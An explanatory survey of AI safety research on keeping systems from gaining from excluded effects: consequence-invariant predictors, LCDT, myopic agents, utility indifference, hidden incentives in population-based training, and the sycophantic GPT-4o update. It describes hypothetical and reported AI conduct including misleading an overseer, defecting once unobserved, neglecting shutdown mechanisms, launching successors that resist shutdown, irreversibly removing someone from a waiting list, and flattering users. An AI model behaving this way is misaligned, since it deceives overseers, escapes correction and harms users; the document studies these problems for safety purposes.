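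### Forecasting one's own effects without gaining from them

A counterfactual oracle can't tell the newspaper what effect publishing a forecast would have. The original proposal for Scientist AI, a system designed to explain and predict without pursuing goals, had a similar limit. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggested that the system make forecasts as though it didn't exist or had no effect on the world.

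In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system whose central part is called the Predictor. The Predictor is allowed to forecast the effects of its own answers, but under what the paper calls *consequence-invariant training*, those effects must not influence how it is trained.

The Predictor receives a statement and some context and estimates the probability that the statement is true. Training pushes it toward the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from updating a broad prior over possible explanations of the world on a fixed dataset. The dataset separates observed facts from people's claims. If a company says its product is safe, the dataset records that the company said so, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. This separation is meant to keep the Predictor from adopting the goals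 and biases of the people whose text it learns from, which is also why the design doesn't start from an existing language model.

No part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its published answers cause or would be expected to cause. This applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice of which saved version to keep. For example, a developer may not choose between two versions by checking how accurate their forecasts proved after publication, because a version that steered events toward its forecasts would look more accurate.

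Future events may still appear in training as things to predict. In the bank example, the developer could ask how likely a run is if the newspaper publishes a forecast of 90%, and how likely if it publishes 10%. The right answers are 90% and 10%, and the Predictor scores lower in training if it gets either wrong. But its score doesn't depend on which forecast the newspaper publishes, so it gains nothing by bringing about a run.

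The decision about what to publish belongs to the *scaffold*, the ordinary code around the Predictor. It looks for a forecast q that would still be right after publication:

q = Q(run | do(publish q)).

Here Q is the Predictor's answer, and "do" means that the forecast is set from outside, so it can affect later events but isn't evidence about earlier ones. If several forecasts meet the condition, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. It might choose 10% over 90% because a run is harmful. If no forecast meets the condition, it can publish the one that comes closest.

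A preference about the outcome therefore still exists, but people write it into the code instead of leaving it to training, and they can choose a bad one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that companies whose predictions have enough influence can steer people toward more profitable outcomes. A company could do this with an honest Predictor by choosing which of its self-fulfilling forecasts to publish.

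The Predictor also serves as a *guardrail*. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm with and without the release. It withholds the answer if the release would raise the log-odds of the harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set amount. For example, an increase in p from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.7. This check assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may not be true in an emergency.

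Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe the same arrangement for actions. For example, an agent in the scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce another weakness, and the code compares these estimates with limits that people have set.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. If two futures are equally probable given the past, swapping them everywhere, including in the questions, should swap them in a consequence-invariant Predictor's answers and change nothing else. In one of their examples, a point moves left or right along a line, and the Predictor's forecasts influence each step. A Predictor that steers the point toward +5 from both sides fails the test because it treats left and right differently, even though they are mirror images.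 But one that steers toward 0 passes, since 0 is its own mirror image.

Passing the test therefore doesn't rule out all steering. The test also gives no protection when past events already determine what will happen, and developers can't easily tell from a system's behaviour whether it passes. Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to build a training objective that meets the informal rule, but they haven't shown that the objective meets the mathematical definition.

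### The safety bound

The exact posterior meets the definition, but a real Predictor will only approximate it. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely a dangerous Predictor is to arise during training. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of the designated harm by more than an accepted limit, with probabilities taken from the posterior. They consider only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors, such as helping a system escape human oversight.

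They group possible Predictors by loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. At any point in training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any loss level among randomly initialised networks. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share at any loss level. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

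If the dangerous share is at most C × R at every loss level, then the overall share is too, because it is an average across the levels. How much this bound guarantees depends on how small R and C are.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small by imagining the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to miss the danger in 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 times. If 1% of Predictors at a given loss level made any particular error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

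They stress that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The number is still a poor guide to R, because errors can have a common cause. A Predictor that generally underestimates gradual psychological harm might make all 10,000 errors because of one flaw, and the dangerous share could then be closer to 1%. They acknowledge a version of this problem in the paper's appendix, where they say their estimate of how rare dangerous Predictors are can fail if harmful errors lie in directions common to a large share of the networks at a given loss level.

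The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariance. Training never rewards harmful effects, so it does not directly favour the Predictors that cause them. It could still favour them by accident if the features that make a network easy to train or accurate are also common in dangerous networks.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R | Proved, provided that C is finite |
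| R is small | Argued from the coordination that serious harm requires |
| C is small | Argued from the lack of any reward for harmful effects |
| With the exact posterior, the guardrail would keep total harm within the limit | Assumed, and to be checked for each use |
| With enough computation, training comes close to the posterior | Assumed |

If the last two assumptions hold, the system becomes safe in the limit of unlimited computation for any values of C and R. The bound is meant to cover training before that point.

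Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them reveals little about the low losses that matter most. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors within a narrow range of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. The paper sets out requirements for a Predictor but reports no implementation, so it has no experimental estimate of R or C.

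### How a stake could return

A Predictor might develop goals of its own even though training never rewards them. Bengio and colleagues argue that such goals would be dangerous only if they led to a coordinated pattern of wrong answers. A Predictor with this pattern counts as dangerous under the bound, whatever the cause. The design also requires the system to state the intermediate claims behind its more considered answers, which would make a hidden plan harder to maintain. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could still hold beliefs it can't express in words.

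This answer is strongest if goals and accuracy are unrelated. But a network might predict better by pursuing goals internally, for instance by deciding which lines of reasoning to follow on a hard question. Training would then favour goal-directed networks for their accuracy. If those networks were also more likely to be dangerous, C could be large even if training never rewarded harmful effects.

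Another concern is that the Predictor's answers change the world from which its successors learn. The rules forbid adding these effects to the dataset of the current training run, but a later run may include them as ordinary observations. A Predictor therefore gains nothing in its own training by making the world more predictable for the next one. (Developers could bring the incentive back by keeping the lines of Predictors whose successors do best.)

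A predictor's influence can build up across runs even if it has no incentive to influence anything. The newspaper's forecasts drifted to 90% because each came from training on the effects of the one before. The Predictor is partly protected against this because it learns a separate answer for each forecast the newspaper might publish. Boeken and colleagues prove that suitably scored conditional forecasts can be both accurate and stable under retraining. But if the newspaper has only published forecasts near 90%, the data contain no direct evidence of what would happen after a forecast of 10%, so the Predictor would have to infer it from other cases.

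Building an agent around the Predictor explicitly reintroduces goals. The scaffold may call on an untrusted agent to propose actions, and Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such combinations to future work. An agent that keeps revising a plan until the guardrail accepts it may end up with a plan whose danger the Predictor underestimates. Errors that would rarely matter in ordinary use could then matter a great deal, because the agent is in effect searching for them.

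The guardrail also checks only for the harms its designers specify. Lu and Bengio recount a case in which a user asked an AI agent whether it could move him up a gym's waiting list. The agent found that the booking system didn't check permissions, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The agent could not undo the removal when the user objected. A guardrail that checks for escape from human oversight would not cover this harm. Lu and Bengio therefore treat the Predictor as one of several safeguards, along with limits on an agent's permissions, independent checks and monitoring.

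## Can the exclusion be built into the decision rule, and would an agent keep it?

Most of the designs described so far change what a developer rewards, so a trained system could still give weight to the excluded effects when it chooses an action. A designer could instead specify the agent's *decision rule*, the procedure it uses to compare actions, so that it ignores those effects. This helps only while the agent keeps the rule, and an agent that can edit its own code or build other agents could remove the rule or leave it out of the agents it builds.

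### Choosing as though nobody will react

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) modifies causal decision theory, in which an agent picks the action whose effects it expects to be best. In the modified version, lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), the agent also assumes that its action can't affect the decisions of any other agent, including people, other AI systems and itself at later times.

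The rule is meant to prevent deception. Shimi and Hubinger doubt that anyone can define deception well enough to forbid it directly, so they look for a broader property that is easier to specify, even if it also rules out some harmless behaviour. Deceiving people means acting to change what they decide, and an LCDT agent has no incentive to do that.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system reports on its own project. A program checks the report and awards 1 point for accuracy. A manager also reads the report and decides whether to extend the project. An extension is worth 3 points to the system, but the manager will grant one only if the report is misleadingly positive.

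In the causal influence diagram, one path runs from the report through the accuracy check to the score, and another runs from the report through the manager's decision to the score. To choose a report, an LCDT agent takes three steps:

1. It finds every path from its own decision to another agent's decision and deletes the last arrow in each. Here, that is the arrow from the report to the manager's decision.
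2. It gives the manager's decision a fixed probability, based on how likely it thought it was to write each report before it began to choose.
3. It picks the report with the highest expected score in the altered diagram.

If the agent initially thought it was equally likely to write either report, it fixes the chance of an extension at 50%, which is worth 1.5 points.

| Report | Points for accuracy | Real chance of an extension | Ordinary score | Chance assumed under LCDT | LCDT score |
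|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 0% | 1 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Misleading | 0 | 100% | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |

An ordinary agent misleads the manager, but an LCDT agent doesn't. The initial expectation doesn't affect this result, because it adds the same amount to both LCDT scores.

One of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems concerns an agent that behaves well only until it gets past its overseer. The agent moves through a series of steps without knowing which one it is in. Defecting earns 1 point and ends the game if the overseer is watching, but earns 4 points if not. Cooperating takes the agent to the next step, or ends the game with no points at the last one. With one observed step followed by one unobserved step, an agent that always defects earns 1 point. An agent that defects with a probability of five eighths at each step earns about 1.56 on average, so it does better by sometimes cooperating.

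An LCDT agent assumes it can't affect the overseer, so it is indifferent between its options in the observed steps. It does better by defecting in the unobserved steps. Since it can't tell which steps are observed, it always defects. Shimi and Hubinger want this result because a developer who sees the agent defect in training can do something about it.

The rule severely limits what an agent can do. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that an LCDT agent can't ask a person to open a door, because it assumes that asking won't change what the person does. If the manager in the example also judged the report's accuracy, the agent would have no reason to prefer one report over the other. For the same reason, an LCDT agent would not respond to the overseer approval that MONA relies on.

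Shimi and Hubinger therefore see LCDT agents mainly as simulators. Their main example is HCH, an imagined process in which a person answers a question with the help of simulated copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. An agent that is scored on matching HCH's answer only has to work out what that answer would be, which doesn't require influencing anybody.

### A false belief or an unusual goal?

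A commenter on the LCDT post argued that the rule leaves an agent with a contradictory picture of the world. Suppose the agent can burn a person's kite, and initially gives itself a 10% chance of doing so. When it considers burning the kite, the rule holds the person's options fixed, so the agent still assumes a 90% chance that the person will be able to fly the kite afterwards. It must either assume that burning the kite does nothing, or plan for a world in which the person flies a kite that no longer exists.

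The critic thought the problem would affect nearly every action, because almost anything an agent does will slightly change what someone else can do later. Another commenter replied that the model will still produce a score for every action, but some of the scores may be poor guides to what the agent should do.

Hubinger accepted that the model is incoherent when the agent makes a decision. The agent can still learn from an accurate model at other times. In his view, it should know that its actions affect people, but "it just shouldn't care about that". On this reading, LCDT specifies what the agent optimises rather than what it believes.

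The two readings can lead to the same choices. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a result by Armstrong that behaving as if an event were certain not to happen is, in a certain sense, equivalent to being indifferent to it. The difference matters more for whether the exclusion lasts. An agent that believed it had no influence on people would soon see evidence against this, but no evidence can refute a goal. Calling the rule a goal doesn't fix the scores in the kite example, though, because the calculation is the same either way.

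An LCDT agent may also do serious harm for a tiny benefit. The critic suggested that it might delete itself to free some disk space, because it assumes that its later decisions will be the same whether or not it does. It might also harm people for similarly little benefit if the harm reached them through their decisions. Hubinger answered that the agent would do these things in training too, where developers could see and correct them. The rule is meant to keep an agent from behaving well in training and badly afterwards, but developers still have to find an agent that behaves well.

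Whether the agent can carry out long plans depends on what it expects its future self to do. If it assumes that it will do nothing after the current step, it has no reason to begin a project that takes two steps. If it expects to keep working, it may lay the foundations of a factory because it expects its later self to finish the building. LCDT therefore allows long-term plans as long as they don't depend on influencing agents. Shimi and Hubinger leave open how the agent should form its expectations about itself.

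### What counts as an agent?

The rule deletes arrows only if the diagram marks the right decisions. If the system models a person as a network of neurons and doesn't mark any part of that network as an agent, nothing stops it from looking for inputs that make the network behave in ways that further the system's objective. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that the guarantees no longer hold in this case. They hope that a system trained on human language will learn to recognise agents, since people tend to describe things as agents, often too readily.

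Even with correct labels, the agent can change what a decision leads to. Suppose a person is about to press button A, and the agent swaps the wires so that A now does what B used to do. The person still decides to press A, so the agent has not influenced the decision in the sense the rule excludes. Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, because it assumes that the person will press A regardless. The commenter who raised the example agreed that this would often make such tricks easy to detect, but worried that developers would train away the tricks they noticed and leave the rest.

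The labels also cause a problem when the system simulates people. An accurate simulation of a person may contain parts that count as agents. When the system considers adjusting the simulation, the rule makes it ignore any effect that passes through those parts, so it may misjudge what the adjustment will do. Hubinger called this a real concern. He thought the system might simulate a person without creating an agent inside itself, but acknowledged that doing so efficiently might be impossible.

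In a discussion of Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a broader objection. He considered a system that designs tiny machines to carry out a task over hours or days. He argued that designing them requires foresight, whatever the system's internal goal, because the design has to produce particular results far beyond the current step. Another participant, arguing from Yudkowsky's position, added that a system that imitates a far-sighted process closely enough to be useful will also reproduce any tendency that process has to deceive.

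Hubinger agreed that the system would have to reason about distant consequences, but said it would do so only to work out what the imitated process would do, and that developers should choose a process that wouldn't deceive anyone. This answers the objection only if such a process exists and the system has the goal of imitating it. Hubinger didn't expect ordinary training on imitation to produce that goal, and his post proposes further steps to find and check a suitable system. He also thought the eventual solution would probably not look much like LCDT, because it is complicated to specify what an agent is.

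### A button that costs the next step

A simpler rule limits the agent's horizon to the current step but doesn't restrict whom it can influence. This should rule out deception in which a system behaves well during training so that developers will deploy it.

One test is a button that gives the agent 1 point in the current step and takes away 10 points in the next. An agent that cares only about the current step should press it, but there are two ways it might still decide not to.

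First, the agent may reason about what similar agents do, an approach called *superrationality*. Its reward depends on whether the agent in the previous step pressed the button. If both use the same reasoning, it can treat its own choice as a sign of what its predecessor chose. Each agent gets 1 − 10 = −9 if they all press and 0 if none do, so refraining looks 9 points better, even though the agent still cares only about its own step.

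Causal decision theory avoids this problem. The previous agent has already acted, so pressing the button now adds 1 point whatever that agent did. LCDT keeps this feature.

Second, the agent may be unsure which step it is in. Suppose that pressing the button now takes 10 points from every step after the thousandth. If the agent thinks there is a probability q that it is already past that point, pressing is worth

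1 − 10q

on average. If q is more than 10%, the agent does better by leaving the button alone. Similarly, an agent that can't tell training from deployment might behave well in case this is training, even if it has no interest in any step but the present one.

LCDT is vulnerable to this kind of uncertainty too. A commenter on the LCDT post imagined someone who runs 1,000 simulated copies of the agent and rewards each copy for taking a particular action. If the real agent can't tell itself from the copies and considers itself equally likely to be any of the 1,001, it will think it is almost certainly a copy and take the action. The reward can come from a simple program that checks the action. This program isn't an agent, so LCDT doesn't delete the path through it.

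These examples concern how an agent reasons, and training may not determine that. An agent trained with MONA could still learn to reason about its predecessors or about which step it is in. A designer could require the agent to always assume that it is the original and knows the current step. That would be a very specific assumption to instil in a trained network, and an agent that held it would misjudge any situation where the assumption was false.

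### Why an indifferent agent lets its off-switch go

An agent that can change itself may change its decision rule. The article *Utility indifference* on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that a paperclip maximiser that would destroy its shutdown button would also delete a shutdown function from its own code. The function can last only if keeping it serves the system's own goals.

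The earliest proposal for giving a system such goals was utility indifference. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI system with goals that nobody fully understands, and a person who is ready to blow it up if it turns against people. The system would normally have reason to seize the detonator first. If it were indifferent to the explosion, it would leave the detonator alone, because the extra step would make its plan less likely to succeed.

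Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a shutdown button. Let U_N be the agent's utility function for normal work and U_S one that rewards shutting down safely. The agent chooses an action a, and people may then press the button. Its combined utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and
U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does.

The term f(a) compensates the agent for the difference:

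f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

If normal work would be worth 10 and shutting down 2, f(a) is 8, so the agent expects 10 whether or not someone presses the button. It won't give up any expected value to change the chance of a press, and it shuts down if someone presses the button.

But f(a) also compensates the agent for damage to its own ability to shut down. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is writing software to control heavy machinery. The agent could make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, though this would take slightly longer. The numbers below are hypothetical.

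| Software | U_N if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | Compensation f(a) | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when someone presses the button | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The second program is disastrous if someone presses the button, but the compensation rises to cover the whole loss, so the agent prefers that program for a gain of 0.1. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will make this choice however small the gain and however large the loss. The same applies when the agent rewrites its own code, so although it has no objection to the button, it won't give up even a tiny gain to keep the button working.

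Utility indifference also has the lottery loophole described earlier, because the agent gains by building an arm that presses the button whenever its luck is bad. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about the button might fix this. They consider the agent's neglect of its off-switch a harder problem, because the compensation that makes the agent indifferent also causes the neglect.

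*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that these results follow from ordinary expected-utility maximisation and have little to do with shutdown buttons in particular. They should therefore apply to other exclusions too. An agent has no reason to protect the mechanism that maintains an exclusion if its score gives no credit for that mechanism, just as agents that ignore future changes to their reward function don't guard that function against accidents.

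In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey considers a version of utility indifference that calculates the compensation only after the agent reaches the point where someone can press the button. Such an agent could still gain by avoiding that point. It might take the button apart if it could put the materials or computing power to slightly better use.

Soares and colleagues reject the general approach of adding penalties, such as one for building machinery without a working button. An agent that would gain by avoiding correction has reason to look for methods the penalties don't cover, and they think it unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if they expect the search to fail. Making the agent put preserving the button above everything else isn't a solution either, because it might then use enormous resources to check repeatedly that the button works.

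*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reports that *causal indifference*, which comes from Taylor's work on ignoring a channel, does better. The agent evaluates its options as though it could not influence which instruction it receives, and it gets no compensation for the loss. If it puts the chance of a shutdown instruction at 10%, the first program in the table is worth 0.9 × 9.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.91, and the second is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91, so the agent has good reason to write software that stops. However, causal indifference gives it no reason to make sure people know enough to give the right instruction.

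### Handing the work to an agent with longer plans

An agent with a short horizon has a similar weakness. Suppose a hypothetical agent counts only the points it earns within the current hour. It would earn 8 points by working alone, but it could also start a second agent that plans years ahead and is better at the work.

| Choice | Points this hour | Later harm | Score for the first agent |
|---|---|---|---|
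| Do the work alone | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Start the second agent with a one-hour horizon | 8.9 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Start the second agent without limiting its horizon | 9 | −1,000 | 9 |

Limiting the second agent's horizon takes a little time and lowers the first agent's score by 0.1 points. Without the limit, the second agent will acquire computers and resist attempts to switch it off, but only after the hour is over. The first agent's own horizon is still one hour, so its objective neither rewards nor penalizes these later effects, and it starts the second agent without the limit to avoid losing the 0.1 points.

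An agent that cares only about this hour's work will, to some extent, build successors that share its goals, since it has no use for a helper that neglects that work. But a helper with longer plans could also do the work very well for its own reasons, such as keeping people from replacing it.

Some formal results seem to point the other way. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proves that an ideal agent will not choose to change its utility function or its discount factor, because it judges every change by its current values. His later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states that this result assumes the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. He considers this assumption reasonable because an agent has no reason to make an effort for no improvement.

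Under that assumption, a short-horizon agent won't lengthen its own horizon if it gains nothing by doing so. But the assumption doesn't rule out a change that brings a small immediate gain, like the extra tenth of a point above. The agent could also start a second agent with different values without changing its own utility function.

### Ways to make the exclusion last

One possible answer is to extend the exclusion to successors. LCDT does this by treating the agent's future self and any agent it creates as other agents. In the example above, an LCDT agent would assume that starting the second agent has no effect on what that agent decides. It would therefore expect no extra points from the second agent's help, and would do the work alone for 8 points.

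The same reasoning applies to self-modification. Shimi and Hubinger show that an LCDT agent expects no benefit from changing its own decision procedure, and assume that it will then do nothing, since that takes the least effort. An ordinary causal agent that has to imitate HCH, however, would alter its internal model of HCH to make the answers easier to predict. The exclusion also has to be complete. When Shimi and Hubinger relaxed the rule so that the agent counted effects passing through one other decision, it modified itself in all but one of the test problems that allowed self-modification.

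An LCDT agent has no reason either to create successors or to avoid creating them. It might start a dangerous program to free some memory, or accidentally produce an agent while improving a simulation. The critic who raised the kite example doubted that an agent could be completely indifferent to its influence on other agents and still reliably avoid creating them.

Other designs give the agent a reason to preserve its safeguards. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that has an incentive to protect its reward function, including the part that makes it shut down, and therefore to pass that part on to its successors. The argument depends on three technical conditions, a favourable environment, and some physical safeguards. Armstrong suggested a simpler approach for utility indifference, in which the system applies a central filter, open to inspection by developers,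 to any new utility function it adopts. He expected a self-improving system to keep the filter unless it had a particular reason not to, such as another agent threatening systems that use it. But he warned that the system might undermine the filter in other ways, for example by placing more value on defecting in situations that the filter doesn't cover.

Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AI systems may be reluctant to create more capable versions of themselves, because a more capable system could threaten the one that built it, just as it could threaten people. Salib expects systems that are able to improve themselves to recognise this risk and usually hold back. Exceptions include systems that don't understand the risk and systems that have learned to control their successors. The argument offers little reassurance about agents with short horizons, because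 a threat from a successor next year gives an agent that cares only about the current hour no reason to hold back.

All of these arguments concern ideal agents, and trained networks may behave differently. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) notes that its models overestimate the ability to self-modify, because they assume that an agent can make any change to itself at any time. A network may have learned to disregard some effect without representing a utility function, and so may never consider whether to keep the habit. It might then keep an exclusion that an ideal agent would drop for a small gain in utility. Hibbard's proof depends on the same idealisation, so a network might also lose an exclusion that an ideal agent would protect.

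This doubt is more reassuring about self-modification than about successors. A network could rewrite its own values only if it could find them among its weights and had access to change them, but permission to run a program is enough for it to hand its work to another agent.

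## When does selection outside the training step bring excluded effects back?

Developers usually train several versions of a system and keep the one that does best. An *outer loop* is a process that selects among trained models or training settings by their results. If the results it uses include effects that the training step ignored, the outer loop can favour versions that cause those effects.

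Selection could bring an excluded effect back in the hypothetical agent that writes its own tests. Training with MONA favoured thorough tests, even though easy tests earned more total reward. A developer who trains several agents with MONA and keeps whichever earns the most total reward will keep one that writes easy tests, if there is one. If each agent has a 5% chance of picking up that habit by accident, the chance that at least one has it is 23% among five agents and 64% among twenty.

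### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues studied this problem in systems whose outputs change the data they later receive, such as a news recommender that changes who its readers are or what they like. They call this change in the data *auto-induced distributional shift*. It can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake.

An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

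For example, a recommender could raise its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. This incentive is present whenever some readers are harder to predict than others. Training only on the current click may hide it, because that training ignores who comes back. An outer loop that compares recommenders after a month includes the effect of who comes back. Even then, a recommender may not pursue the incentive, because driving the right readers away is hard to learn or because improving its predictions raises accuracy more.

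Myopic training hides incentives in this sense, so its protection depends on the rest of the development process not using later rewards either.

A system may ignore an incentive because the incentive is hidden from it or because it failed to learn, and the two are difficult to tell apart from its behaviour. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

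### A game against one's past self

In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on this choice and the previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |

Defecting raises the agent's immediate reward by 1/2 and lowers its next reward by 1, whatever the agent did before. Steady cooperation earns 0 per step, and steady defection earns −1/2. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should defect. Defection is the desired result in this test, because cooperation would show that later rewards had influenced the agent.

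Agents trained with an ordinary policy gradient on the immediate reward passed. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which is normally used to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps (the interval), it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly changes every learner's settings. The copies keep what the originals have learned, so this outer loop selects behaviour directly. Each learner's score was its reward on the last step of the interval.

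Many of these agents learned to cooperate, even though the training step still used only the immediate reward. Populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners, and cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give the outer loop more opportunities to copy it.

A second test gave similar results for prediction. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero on the next step. Predicting that high adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. Learners in large populations often did this, but plain learners didn't.

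### Why selection favoured cooperation

One explanation is that the outer loop covers a longer period than the training step. A learner that cooperates throughout a ten-step interval scores 0 on the last step, and one that defects throughout scores −1/2, so the cooperator is more likely to survive. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues tried a different outer loop that adjusted the learners to maximise their total reward over the interval. The learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

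Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it selected learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's current policy and its situation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is probably receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

The table below extends one of their examples, in which five learners all cooperate until learner 1 switches to defection. After each step, the outer loop copies the best learner's policy onto the worst learner, which keeps its own previous choice.

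| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Each of the other three | What the outer loop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Copies learner 1 onto learner 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Copies learner 2 onto learner 1, which changes nothing |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto learner 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto learner 1, which changes nothing |
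| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto learner 2 |

Defection spreads once, because it scores higher than cooperation on the step when a learner first tries it. After that it scores lower, and from the sixth step everyone cooperates again. The superrational agent with the button treated its own choice as a sign of what its predecessor had done. Here selection has the same effect without any learner needing to reason that way.

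The correlation can also affect a single learner without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues trained agents by Q-learning with no weight on future rewards. Each agent tracks the average reward from each action and chooses the one with the higher average, except that one time in ten it acts at random. If cooperation and defection were equally common as the previous choice, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect.

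An agent that has mostly been cooperating usually gets 0 for cooperating. Its occasional random defections earn 1/2, which eventually makes defection look better. The agent then switches to defecting, which earns 1/2 on the first step and −1/2 on each later step. Eventually defection looks worse again, and the agent goes back to cooperating. In 3 of 5 runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Over 30 runs, including those five, 10 agents mostly cooperated, and the behaviour persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps.

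The researchers, however, set these agents' first "previous choice" to cooperation and gave them an artificial memory of defecting and getting −1/2. Without such a start, the agents always learned to defect. The Q-learning result therefore shows that a short-sighted learner can pick up a long-term incentive by itself, but not that this is common.

### Selection in the news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also applied population-based training to their simulated news recommender, copying the most accurate of 20 learners every 10 steps. These recommenders became accurate sooner than ones trained without selection. Their readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster.

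More accurate recommenders change their readers more even without an incentive to, so the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy. At low accuracy, selection changed readers less than plain training did. It changed them more only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good at the task before selection can exploit the incentive. A developer who tested only a weak model could therefore miss the problem.

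The pattern also depended on the simulation's setup. It appeared when the types of reader were about equally common at the start and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests did.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* to hide the incentive again. Each learner starts in its own copy of the environment and moves to the next copy after every step. In the game, a learner that cooperates still gives up 1/2, but the benefit of 1 now goes to the next learner to arrive. That learner is a rival, so cooperating no longer helps the cooperator survive selection.

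Context swapping works best when there are more copies than steps between selections, so that no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. It also requires that the copies don't influence one another. In both tests, it reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. None of the Q-learning agents mostly cooperated with context swapping in place.

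In the recommender, context swapping made no significant difference to how much selection changed the readers. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this environment because the copies become different over time. Readers in one copy may come to prefer sport and those in another politics, so the best recommendation depends on which copy the learner is in.

When Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation, context swapping slowed the recommenders' learning at first, so readers' interests changed less. But the variety of readers eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and by the end interests had changed more than they did without swapping. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that each learner eventually returns to copies it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

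Their path-specific score also applied the exclusion to the outer loop, which slowed the drift. But the score took readers' baseline interests from a simulator, and a company testing a chatbot on real people has no such source.

### Choosing versions by user tests

The closest documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers created many candidate versions and used intelligence and safety evaluations to narrow them to a handful. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares results from groups of users given different versions. Users preferred the responses of one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered users and was too eager to keep conversations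 going. OpenAI released it anyway, and began to withdraw it three days later because it was so sycophantic.

Training on ratings of single replies ignores whether a user returns the next day. If developers then choose between versions of the model by comparing how often users return each day, they extend the optimisation horizon from one reply to several days. This can favour a version that changes its users, for instance by making them more dependent on it, even if the training step never rewarded that.

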